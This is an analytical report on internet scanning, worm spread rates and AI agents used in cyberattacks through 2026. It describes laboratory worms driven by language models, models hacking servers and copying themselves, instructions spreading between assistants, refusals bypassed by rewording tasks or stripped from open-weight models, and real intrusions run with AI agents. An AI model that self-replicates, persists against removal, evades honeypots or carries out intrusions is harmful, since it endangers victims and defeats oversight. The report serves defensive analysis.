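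Many of the busiest sources are universities scanning for research or companies such as Censys that catalog everything connected to the internet, rather than attackers. At Delft, such institutions were 0.16% of the sources and sent almost a third of the packets. NICT attributes 55% of its 2025 traffic to surveys. Of all packets, 34% came from 87 known organizations and 21% from unidentified sources that NICT classed as surveys because they tried at least 30 ports and sent at least 300,000 packets in a single day. An attacker who scanned on that scale would be classed the same way, so the reliably benign share is closer to a third than to a half.

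Survey traffic can also hide changes in other scanning. NICT's total rose by only 2% in 2025, but the survey share fell from 60% to 55%, so the remaining traffic grew by about 15%, from roughly 273 billion packets to 315 billion.

That remainder stayed roughly level through the year, although one of its sources disappeared. RapperBot, a network of perhaps 60,000 infected devices, lost contact with its control servers in August 2025, probably because of the US prosecution of its alleged operator, which was announced around the same time. By then, newer malware that NICT calls MountBot had already begun taking over some of the same kinds of video recorder.

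Early 2026 brought no jump like those of 2001 or 2009. *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Oct-Dec 2025)* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, describes a gradual rise in traffic from October at sensors in Japan and abroad. The team's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) reports a dip in February, then a return to about the January level.

### Why break-ins did not grow thirtyfold

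A network telescope cannot count break-ins. The closest measure in the Delft record is the number of machines that scan, because malware such as Mirai turns its victims into scanners. If break-ins had grown thirtyfold, that number should have grown a great deal too, but it has fallen since 2017, while daily packets have risen more than sevenfold. This suggests that harm did not grow in step with probes, though the evidence is indirect because criminals who steal data or demand ransoms don't need to make their victims scan.

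Part of the explanation is that many of the extra probes were never attacks. A company that checks all 65,536 ports on a machine sends at least 65,536 probes without trying to break in. But the main reason is that real attack attempts mostly repeat the same few tricks. Suppose 10 machines out of 1,000 lack the patch for a certain flaw. The first sweep takes over those 10. The next 29 fail against the same 990 patched machines, so thirty sweeps do no more harm than one unless somebody connects another unpatched machine in the meantime.

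Repeated probes for the same weakness are not independent, because if the first fails, the rest almost certainly will too. A machine with the right patch resists its ten-thousandth probe from Conficker as easily as its first. Extra probes do find newly connected weak machines sooner, but only up to a point. An unused address at Delft received about 150 probes a day in 2015 and about 4,800 in 2024. Even at the 2015 rate, a machine with a weakness that attackers often looked for was unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

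Network operators have mostly ignored scanning. In January 2014, the University of Michigan's research scans made it the third-largest source of scan traffic on the internet, and an operator could have blocked them with a single firewall rule. After almost two years of these scans, Durumeric and colleagues could still reach all but 0.05% of the address space. More than half of the organizations that blocked the scans took over a year to do so. The researchers suggest that most operators do not see scanning as a serious threat.

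Newly announced flaws are the exception, because few machines have the patch at first. Heartbleed, a flaw announced in April 2014, let anyone read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of many web servers. New scans began within 24 hours, and scan traffic to secure web servers was more than double its earlier level for several days. Of the 27 machines that ran large scans in the following week, only 5 had previously scanned the port those servers use. The damage in that period depends on whether machines are patched before attackers reach them.

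### What to look for with AI agents

AI agents could remove the main reason why more probes have done so little extra harm, because an agent can change its approach after a failure and may succeed on a later attempt. The variety of attempts will therefore be a better measure of the danger than their number. Network telescopes cannot measure this variety because they do not reply to probes, which leaves an agent nothing to react to. Measuring it requires honeypots that reply convincingly enough to keep an agent engaged.

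The number of unrelated operators also matters. At Berkeley, a small number of machines produced three years of rising scan volume before the volume stopped depending on any of them. A wave of agent-driven intrusions by one group would resemble the scanning of 1998 more than that of 2001. Stronger evidence of constant background traffic would be attacks that continue at the same level after police arrest a major operator, as scanning did after the RapperBot case. Another sign would be agents putting substantial effort into targets that attackers used to ignore, such as a tiny firm or a program with a few hundred users.

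Any sign of this change has to last for months, because many surges in scanning have faded within weeks. Analysts will also have to distinguish criminals' agents from those that security companies use to test systems. If agent traffic resembles scanning, legitimate users could account for a third of it or more.

The change from rare to constant scanning could take years or days. At Berkeley, scans began growing steadily about three years before they outnumbered legitimate connections. By 2014, anyone could download a fast scanner, and traffic to the router port went from negligible to billions of probes within days. Agent attacks would probably grow at the slower pace if every criminal group had to build its own system, and at the faster pace if somebody released a package that worked with an open-weight model.

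Even then, agents would not match the volume of port scanning, because their attempts cost money. If each attempt cost five cents, one every 13 seconds would cost about $120,000 a year per address, far more than an ordinary target could yield. One attempt a day would cost about $18 a year. The target would still face a constant stream of tailored attacks, but this would add only one attempt a day to the nearly 7,000 packets an address already receives.

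## How worms spread, with and without a language model

The worms of 2001 made scanning constant because every machine they entered began searching for more. How fast a worm grows depends on how many attempts each infected machine makes and how likely each attempt is to succeed. Code Red, one of those worms, made thousands of attempts an hour from each machine, and nearly all failed. A worm that researchers tested in 2026 uses a language model to work out how to enter each machine. It makes only a few attempts a day, but about a third of them succeed. One equation roughly describes both worms, and a small addition to it shows when an outbreak dies out.

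### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Suppose that N machines on the internet have the flaw a worm exploits, and that the worm has infected a fraction a of them. Each infected machine tries random addresses. Its spread rate is

K = attempts per hour × chance that an attempt finds a vulnerable machine

At the start, K is the number of new machines that one infected machine infects per hour. Later, some attempts hit machines that already have the worm, so the number falls to K(1 − a). There are Na infected machines, so the number of new infections in a short time dt is

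N da = Na × K(1 − a) dt

Dividing by N and by dt gives the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in which anyone can infect anyone else:

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

To solve it, collect everything that contains a on one side, which gives da/[a(1 − a)] = K dt, and integrate:

ln[a/(1 − a)] = K(t − T)

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

T is the moment when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. The outbreak grows exponentially well before T and slows down well after it, because few uninfected machines remain. An outbreak that starts from one machine reaches T after about ln(N)/K hours.

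### Code Red

Code Red attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, about a month after the flaw it used became public. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted the logistic equation to the hourly number of probes that reached one organization during the outbreak. The best fit put K, the number of servers each infected server compromised per hour early in the outbreak, at about 1.8.

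According to CAIDA (2001), an internet measurement group in San Diego, the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. There are about 4.3 billion internet addresses, so a random attempt had roughly a 1 in 12,000 chance of finding one of those computers. The fitted K of 1.8 per hour therefore implies that each infected machine made about 1.8 × 12,000 = 21,600 attempts an hour, or 6 a second.

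With these numbers, the worm should have taken ln(360,000)/1.8, or about seven hours, to spread from one machine to half of them. CAIDA dates the start of the outbreak to around 10:00 UTC, and the fitted curve reaches the halfway point just before 17:00. The equation also gives a peak of about 2,700 new infections a minute, while CAIDA observed more than 2,000. This is a good fit for an equation that treats all machines as identical and ignores firewalls.

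An outbreak like this is hard to notice early. At a K of 1.8, the first 10,000 infections take about five hours and the next 170,000 take two. An attacker who already controls 10,000 suitable machines can skip those first five hours.

An earlier version of Code Red spread much more slowly because of a programming mistake. Its copies all tried the same sequences of addresses, so new copies mostly repeated earlier attempts. Infections grew linearly instead of exponentially, and the worm never took over many machines. Exponential growth requires each new copy to try addresses that earlier copies haven't.

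The July worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as programmed, and resumed on August 1. This time the fitted K was about 0.7. The program had not changed, so each machine was presumably making as many attempts as before, and the number of vulnerable servers must have fallen to a little under 40% of the July figure. Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed more than half of the servers in the meantime.

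Patching on that scale slows a worm but does not stop it. With 140,000 vulnerable servers and a K of 0.7, an outbreak from one machine would take about 17 hours instead of seven to reach half of them. The worm would still eventually reach the rest, because in the logistic equation the infected share, a, approaches 1 however small K is.

### Why some worms die out and others last for years

Real outbreaks can shrink because people clean or restart infected machines. Let r be the fraction of infected machines that lose the infection each hour. If those machines stay vulnerable, the equation becomes

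da/dt = K·a·(1 − a) − r·a

When a is close to zero, the right-hand side is approximately (K − r)·a, so the outbreak grows if K is greater than r and dies out if K is smaller. An infected machine stays infected for 1/r hours on average and infects K others per hour, so it infects K/r others in total. If K/r is below one, each generation of infections is smaller than the last.

Above the threshold, the outbreak settles at the level where new infections balance removals. Setting da/dt to zero gives

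a = 1 − r/K

Cleaning alone would have pushed Code Red below the threshold in July only if owners had cleaned each server within 33 minutes on average. If they had taken a week, K would have had to fall to about 0.006, or 1/300 of its July value. Patching lowers K by making vulnerable machines rarer, but at that pace of cleaning, about 1,200 unpatched servers worldwide would have been enough to keep the worm spreading.

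Code Red came back after its July shutdown because a few machines with wrong clocks had kept spreading it. It then returned every month. In the months after July 2001, Staniford and colleagues counted 139,000 different machines infected with Code Red attacking the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

If owners patch every machine they clean, the worm eventually runs out of vulnerable machines and disappears. It can last for years if cleaned machines stay vulnerable, or if new vulnerable machines keep coming online.

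Mirai shows what happens when cleaned machines stay vulnerable. It got into cameras, routers and video recorders by trying passwords set by manufacturers. Restarting a device removed the malware but left the password unchanged. According to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, Mirai doubled in size every 76 minutes in its first hours, a K of about 0.55 per hour. At that rate, restarts alone would have ended the outbreak only if every device had restarted about every two hours. With weekly restarts, the equation predicts that about 99% of vulnerable devices would be infected at any time, and that a restarted device would be reinfected in about two hours.

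*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracks the malware over seven months. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then leveled off between 200,000 and 300,000, as one would expect when reinfections balance removals. After someone published Mirai's source code at the end of September 2016, competing operators released their own variants, some of which could infect devices that the original could not. Infections peaked at about 600,000 in late November and fell to roughly 100,000 by the end of February 2017, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. The equation cannot predict such swings because it holds K, r and the number of vulnerable devices fixed.

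Investigators identified Mirai's author in January 2017, but by then this mattered little. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 separate clusters of control infrastructure, so other operators could continue the attacks. Those operators and the unchanged passwords help explain why Mirai's descendants were still attacking decoys in 2026.

Even when a patch exists, many owners take months to install it. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It used a flaw that had been patched months earlier. Later that year NotPetya, which caused more than $10 billion in damage, used the same flaw. Both worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders knew which flaws to fix. They would not have that advantage against a worm that looks for a different weakness on each machine.

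### A worm that looks for weaknesses itself

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested such a worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, running it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Every machine had at least one weakness, such as an unpatched flaw, a default password or an insecure setting. The worm started on a single machine with no information about the others. An open-weight language model from 2025, small enough to run on one graphics processor (GPU), selected the worm's actions.

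In seven days without human help, the worm on average identified the weakness of 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started working copies of itself on 20.4. The 23.1 machines make up 70% of the 33 on the network. The paper puts this at 73.8%, but that is their share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm identified. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the language model's training data ended. The worm could look up public information about the flaws, and it took control of those machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners could therefore have very little time to install a patch once a flaw becomes public, compared with the months that WannaCry's victims had.

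Unlike a worm that repeats a fixed attack, one that can vary its attempts can benefit from trying the same machine again. On the four most resistant machines, 10 of 222 attempts succeeded, or about one in 22.

### A rough spread rate for the laboratory worm

Guan and colleagues do not report K, but their results allow a rough estimate. The worm needed about five days to reach half of the 33 machines. Reaching half takes ln(33)/K hours in the logistic equation, so K is about 3.5 ÷ 120, or 0.03 per hour. At that rate, an infected machine infects another about every day and a half.

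K is so low partly because infected machines attempt takeovers infrequently. Over the 15 runs, the worm made 996 attempts to take over a machine, an average of about 66 attempts and 20.4 working copies per run. About 31% of attempts led to a new infection. At that success rate, a K of 0.03 means each infected machine makes about one attempt every ten hours. Each attempt is slow because the language model has to answer hundreds of requests per target.

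| | Code Red, July 2001 | Laboratory worm, 2026 (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by each infected machine | 21,600 an hour | one every 10 hours |
| Chance that an attempt infects a machine | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 3 |
| Spread rate (K) | 1.8 per hour | 0.03 per hour |
| Time from one machine to half | 7 hours, with 360,000 vulnerable machines | 5 days, with 33 vulnerable machines |
| Average cleaning time needed to end the outbreak | under 33 minutes | under 33 hours |

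Each attempt by the laboratory worm was about 4,000 times as likely to succeed as one by Code Red, but Code Red made about 200,000 times as many attempts. The laboratory worm's K was therefore about one-sixtieth of Code Red's. If it could keep up this pace among 360,000 equally vulnerable machines, it would need about 18 days to infect half of them.

The estimate could be several times too high or too low, because the worm grew roughly linearly at first instead of following the logistic curve. K would be about 0.14 if the first machine had done all the early spreading alone, and about 0.01 if the spreading were divided evenly among all the machines infected during the week.

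The linear growth probably has a cause similar to the mistake in the first Code Red. In the main runs, the copies sent their language model requests to a shared pool of 30 GPUs, which served all 15 runs at once, instead of running their own models. A new copy therefore added another machine to attack from, but no computing power. If computing power was the bottleneck, twice as many copies would each have worked about half as fast.

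### Whether the worm can supply its own computing power

Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm costs its operator nothing per additional victim, because it runs on hijacked computers. This would remove the expense that otherwise keeps agent attacks from becoming as common as port scans. But the operator avoids that expense only if the worm captures GPUs fast enough to run its growing number of copies.

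In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm the passwords to machines with GPUs. In 22 of 32 attempts, it got both the language model and a new copy of itself running there. When the new copy used a language model running elsewhere, the worm succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts.

By a rough estimate from these figures, the worm's computing power would have doubled in about a week if nobody had removed any copies. Each of the 15 runs had the equivalent of two GPUs, so one GPU supported about ten new infections in a week. Five of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs, so about 1.5 of those ten infections would have been on machines with a GPU. Allowing for the extra failures in setting up the language model reduces that to a little more than one new GPU for each existing one.

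Most office networks probably have far fewer than one GPU for every seven machines. If only one machine in 100 had a suitable GPU, the worm could use each GPU it controlled to capture another only about every 13 weeks, and it would have to rely on computing power from outside the network. Its operator could rent GPUs, but would then be back to paying for every attempt, and the rental company could shut them off.

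Air, Volkov and colleagues tested this harder kind of copying in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). In their experiments, an agent had to break into a server, copy a complete language model onto it and get that model running. The table shows how often this worked, excluding runs in which the agent refused to take part.

| Language model | Runs that produced a working copy |
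|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models installed the larger Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because their developers do not release them for download. That Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, which its success rate leaves out. Counting those runs as failures lowers the rate sharply, to 7%. But Air and colleagues found that describing the task differently could get around the refusals, so a defender could not rely on them.

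The smaller Qwen model also copied itself across a chain of servers. It started on a machine in Canada and broke into servers in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy carrying out the next break-in. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

Each link in this chain took less than an hour, while the Toronto worm's machines needed more than a day per infection. The chain was faster mostly because Air and colleagues told the agent which server to attack, and because that server had a suitable GPU, one simple weakness and no defenses. A real worm would first have to find such servers, which the researchers consider the most likely bottleneck outside the laboratory.

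The threshold also applies to copies like these. If each copy of the smaller Qwen model made only one attempt, it would leave 0.33 successors on average, and the chain would soon end. For the chain to grow, each copy would have to make more than three attempts before someone shut it down. At the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, two attempts would be enough.

### Reach against tailoring

Guan and colleagues write that AI-driven worms can combine the reach of older worms with the tailoring that used to take human experts.

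The experiment gives good evidence that the worm tailored its attacks. The worm did about as well on general weaknesses, such as weak passwords and bad settings, as on documented software flaws. No single patch would have stopped it, unlike Code Red, which relied on one flaw that could be fixed to protect every machine that had it. Fixing one machine's weakness would have protected that machine and lowered K by roughly 3%.

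The evidence for reach is much weaker because the 33 machines were unusually easy targets. All were meant to be vulnerable, every machine could connect to every other, and the network had no antivirus software or human defenders. On a real network, the worm would waste many of its slow attempts on machines it could not enter.

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If machines stay infected for ten days on average, a K of 0.03 means that each one infects about seven others, so the outbreak grows. If only one machine in ten is as weak as those in the laboratory, each infected machine infects about 0.7 others, and the outbreak dies out. For the outbreak to grow, more than about one machine in seven must be that weak, though given the uncertainty in K, this threshold could be anywhere from 3% to 42% of machines.

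Real conditions could shift this point in either direction. The worm made no effort to hide, so an alert company might find it in much less than ten days. But an agent might also recognize a well-protected machine and quickly give up on it, leaving more time for weak ones. Infected machines also vary in how hard they are to clean. Mirai did not survive a reboot, but in two runs a copy of this worm set itself up to start again after being stopped, without being instructed to.

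Cleaning also has to remove every copy. In one run, the researchers mistakenly included the network's administrator passwords with the worm, and it spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours they stopped every copy except one they had overlooked, which started a second outbreak. They left this run out of their averages.

The laboratory worm didn't need a person to tailor each attack, but it needed computing time instead, which is also scarce but keeps getting cheaper. About two-thirds of its failures to take control came from faulty attack code rather than the wrong approach, and better language models should make fewer such mistakes. Faster models would also allow more attempts. If attempts became ten times faster and their success rate stayed the same, K would rise to 0.3, not far below Mirai's 0.55.

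The need for large GPUs may not last either. *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Arntz, October 2026) reports a warning that small AI models might be able to spread across vulnerable smart devices within months. If a model can run on the devices it infects, each new victim adds computing power, and growth can become exponential. The warning is only a forecast, though, and the Toronto worm still depended on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

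### Instructions that spread between AI assistants

Another kind of worm consists of instructions that one AI assistant passes to another in ordinary messages. If the second assistant adopts them, it passes them on too. This kind doesn't need stolen GPUs, because its victims already have language models.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a worm's instructions could spread between AI assistants. The tests used an isolated copy of OpenClaw, a program that runs personal AI assistants and has more than 40,000 active installations. The instructions took hold, ran and spread onward in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% to 84% across five language models. Some chains reached five assistants, the longest that the researchers tested. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), instructions passed between three different assistant programs without any human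 action after the start.

Zhang and colleagues also used an equation with a removal rate to project how far such an outbreak could spread. If people clean 5% of infected assistants in each round of contacts, at least 95% of assistants end up infected. If they clean half of them in each round, between 37% and 58% are still infected. But the projection assumes that every assistant contacts five others per round, which nobody has measured. It also doesn't specify the length of a round, so it gives no K per hour to compare with Code Red's.

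The projection also assumes that owners leave their assistants unprotected. OpenClaw has an isolation setting that completely stopped the attack in tests, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary protections switched on.

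## AI agents breaking into systems: cost per attempt and what has been observed

Researchers kept the worms described above on isolated or specially prepared machines. On the open internet, criminals and governments already use AI agents to break into organizations, though a person usually picks the target and oversees the run. The best figures for the cost of such an attempt come from UK government tests.

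### The price of getting through a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through without human help. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

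*Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) collects the results that AISI published between April and July. In one test, The Last Ones, the model starts on an ordinary machine inside a company, with no passwords, and has to steal the contents of an internal database using at most 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and another test, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. By late July, four publicly released closed models and one open-weight model, Kimi K3, had finished The Last Ones.

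AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way to compromise it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

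| Range | Model | Runs that finished | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | none | $1.19 |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | none | about $46 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none | about $85 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | not published |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (May version) | 6 of 10 | not published |
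| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not published |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 (median) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) |

At $50 an hour, 20 hours of expert work would cost $1,000. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of half the 32 steps for about $85, so even an unfinished run replaced a good deal of paid labor.

These prices mostly cover moving through a network, because the models did not have to break in from outside. The Last Ones is designed to start inside the company's network, and Zero Energy also started inside because a configuration mistake gave the models more access than AISI intended. No security team was watching either network, and Zero Energy has no cloud systems or real users. AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its released models.

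A real attempt would therefore fail more often. If each attempt cost $168 and 1 in 100 worked, each success would have to bring in more than $16,800 for the attacker to profit. Extortion from a company can bring in far more than that. But Herley cited a price of less than twenty cents each for ordinary infected machines sold in bulk, and an attacker who sells at that price could not afford even a $1.19 run.

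The AISI study of the first two ranges also found that each doubling of the tokens a model uses adds about the same amount of progress, with no sign of leveling off. An attacker who has spent $10 on one network would have to spend another $10 for the next increment, then $20, then $40. That $80 total would also pay for a $10 attempt on each of eight networks, which may work better where weakly protected networks are common. Weaker models can also stall however many tokens they use, as GLM-5.2 did after about 11 steps of The Last Ones.

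Model fees don't include human labor. AISI had models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform and reports that one found an attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' data, for under £150 in tokens. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. But when models reviewed the platform's source code, experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the rest, which took more human time than any other approach. Carlini and colleagues had the same difficulty with browser extensions. An attacker can check a suspected weakness more easily by letting the agent try it, although failed attempts can alert the victim.

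The public can use the models that solved Zero Energy only with safeguards on, and OpenAI vets users who want a more permissive version. Open-weight models have no such controls, and their built-in refusals give little protection. Crosley reports that a team that had never done this before removed the refusals from GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, for about $4,400, and that other developers published versions without them within days of the model's release. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber ability. If that gap stays the same, a downloadable model could match the Zero Energy result in the first half of 2027.

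### Two campaigns in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its AI coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government institutions. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and helped decide which data to take. It also analyzed the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. A $500,000 payment would cover the model fees for about 3,000 runs at the Zero Energy price.

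In November 2025, Anthropic reported a campaign by a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion.

If people still do 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff can attack five to ten times as many targets. But each target still takes human labor, as it did for the fraudster who automated the mailing and answered the replies by hand. People also chose the 30 targets for their intelligence value, so the campaign was a cheaper tailored attack, still far from background traffic.

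### What 832 banned accounts were doing

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give a broader picture of how attackers use AI than single cases can. They studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's requests to a standard catalog of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

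Most users wanted help preparing attacks. About 69% of the accounts used the model to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, which is the kind of work AISI's ranges test. Those 54 had the highest average risk scores of any group the researchers singled out by technique.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Users asked less often for help with phishing and building tools, and more often for help with work inside networks they had apparently already entered. Guru and colleagues conclude that users were moving toward riskier work without becoming more skilled themselves. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score.

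An account can score high without having broken into anything, so the increase from 33% to 56% does not measure successful attacks. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample does not show what share of attackers use AI. But it does show that most of the users Anthropic caught were not running automated intrusions, even though 80% of them had access to an agent through Claude Code.

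The 2025 espionage group also shows that a list of an attacker's techniques is a poor guide to how dangerous the attacker is. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used, but it received the maximum risk score of 100. The difference was that it had built software that let the agent carry out one stage of an attack after another. Until 2026, attackers who wanted such software usually had to assemble it themselves.

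### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free agentic offensive framework, which is software that lets AI agents carry out security tests or, when misused, intrusions. ARTEX doesn't include a language model, so the user connects one and describes a goal in ordinary language. The agents then choose and run the steps.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (November 13, 2026) reports that attackers were misusing ARTEX by August. Some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. On the attackers' systems that investigators could examine, the most common language models were cheap ones from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which showed no sign of refusing when the attacker described the work as a security test. The FBI judged that ARTEX lets people with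 little technical skill run complex intrusions against several targets at once.

*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and governments have used Artex. The FBI notice describes financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an October campaign that the security company CrowdStrike attributed to a group based in China. The campaign targeted more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them. If planted malware is the measure of a serious break-in, fewer than 5% of the targets suffered one, compared with 12 out of 12 in Zero Energy.

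Official warnings followed within a few weeks of each other. On November 24, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency as calling the rise "marked" and reporting incidents in several sectors. The agency named five frameworks besides ARTEX and attributed the low cost of the attacks to cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models.

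The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed with *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, but did not say how many. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) extended the bureau's earlier warning about ARTEX to cover the whole class of tools. The bureau uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI here. It said the campaigns had begun by October and added law enforcement to the sectors under attack, but it gave no count either.

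According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, the whole month would have brought about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the spring level. Many of these breaches may involve AI, but the figure counts them all, whatever tools the attackers used.

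### How to recognize an agent

The victim of an intrusion can see requests arriving and commands running on its machines, but not the attacker's computer, so the best evidence of an AI agent is a combination of speed and adaptation. The FBI lists three common characteristics of agents: they make decisions quickly, rapidly change requests that have failed, and use credentials they have just discovered. Ordinary attack scripts are just as fast, but they mostly repeat a fixed routine. A skilled person can learn from a failed request, but can't do so hundreds of times an hour.

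Some ARTEX traffic is easier to identify because it includes the tool's name. The FBI warns that attackers may change such labels, so a defender who looks only for the name would mostly catch careless attackers.

Agents are also noisy for now, because they try many things in quick succession. The NCSC considers them easy to detect for this reason, but warns that later frameworks may be quieter. Detection also depends on the defender's software. When AISI tested its own research platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, while a more advanced one recognized some of it as abnormal.

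Researchers have also built honeypots to detect AI agents. The first ones, from late 2024, contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a human attacker or an ordinary script would not. This has become less reliable because developers now train models to ignore such instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) instead built decoy services that require a response before releasing files an attacker would want. One, for example, requires a short written explanation, which different models word differently. Other requests reveal how the harness, the software around the model, handles delays and passwords.

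With this method, the researchers identified the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment, they identified the right harness from four candidates in 92% of runs. Agents told to give a false name still wrote in ways that helped identify the model.

Real attackers would be harder to identify, because they can use models and harnesses that are not on the researchers' list. They can also try to avoid honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, and in 19% without them. If agents that check for honeypots avoid them, honeypots will mostly record agents that don't check.

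Fingerprinting can help measure how much agent traffic there is, but it can't by itself show how many operators are behind it, because even a perfect match identifies only the software. Two unrelated gangs that both run ARTEX with the same DeepSeek model could look like one attacker, and a single gang that switches models could look like two.

### Why every count is uncertain

There could be more AI-assisted intrusions than have been reported. A company that discovers its data was stolen may never learn what software took it. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which investigators identified the attacker's model and harness only because the attacker had accidentally left session logs and settings exposed. Anthropic can see what its own customers do, but not what criminals do with open-weight models, which the FBI found were the most common choice among ARTEX users.

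Some figures may also be too high, or may count something other than break-ins. In October, a Chinese group used ARTEX in an attack on ConnectWise, a company that supplies software to IT service providers. The FBI wrote that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts. The Hacker News, citing Microsoft's investigation, gives the same number for accounts that the agents tried to sign in to. Attempts on 2,250 accounts might lead to a handful of break-ins or to hundreds. CISA's "numerous incidents" could also refer to either attempts or break-ins.

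Installations of ARTEX are easier to count than attacks, but the counts differ widely. The FBI notice cites researchers who had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet by early November. A later count was 8,427, but it included every panel that appeared at any point in nearly six months of crawl data. Both counts leave out private installations and include panels that belong to researchers and security testers.

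Reports can also rise without a matching rise in attacks, because companies look harder for intrusions after an official warning and because one attack on a supplier can lead to a separate report from each of its customers. The ConnectWise attack alone could in principle have produced more reports than Japan received in those 16 days. The increase in Japan is still too large to dismiss, but part of it might come from a few attacks on suppliers.

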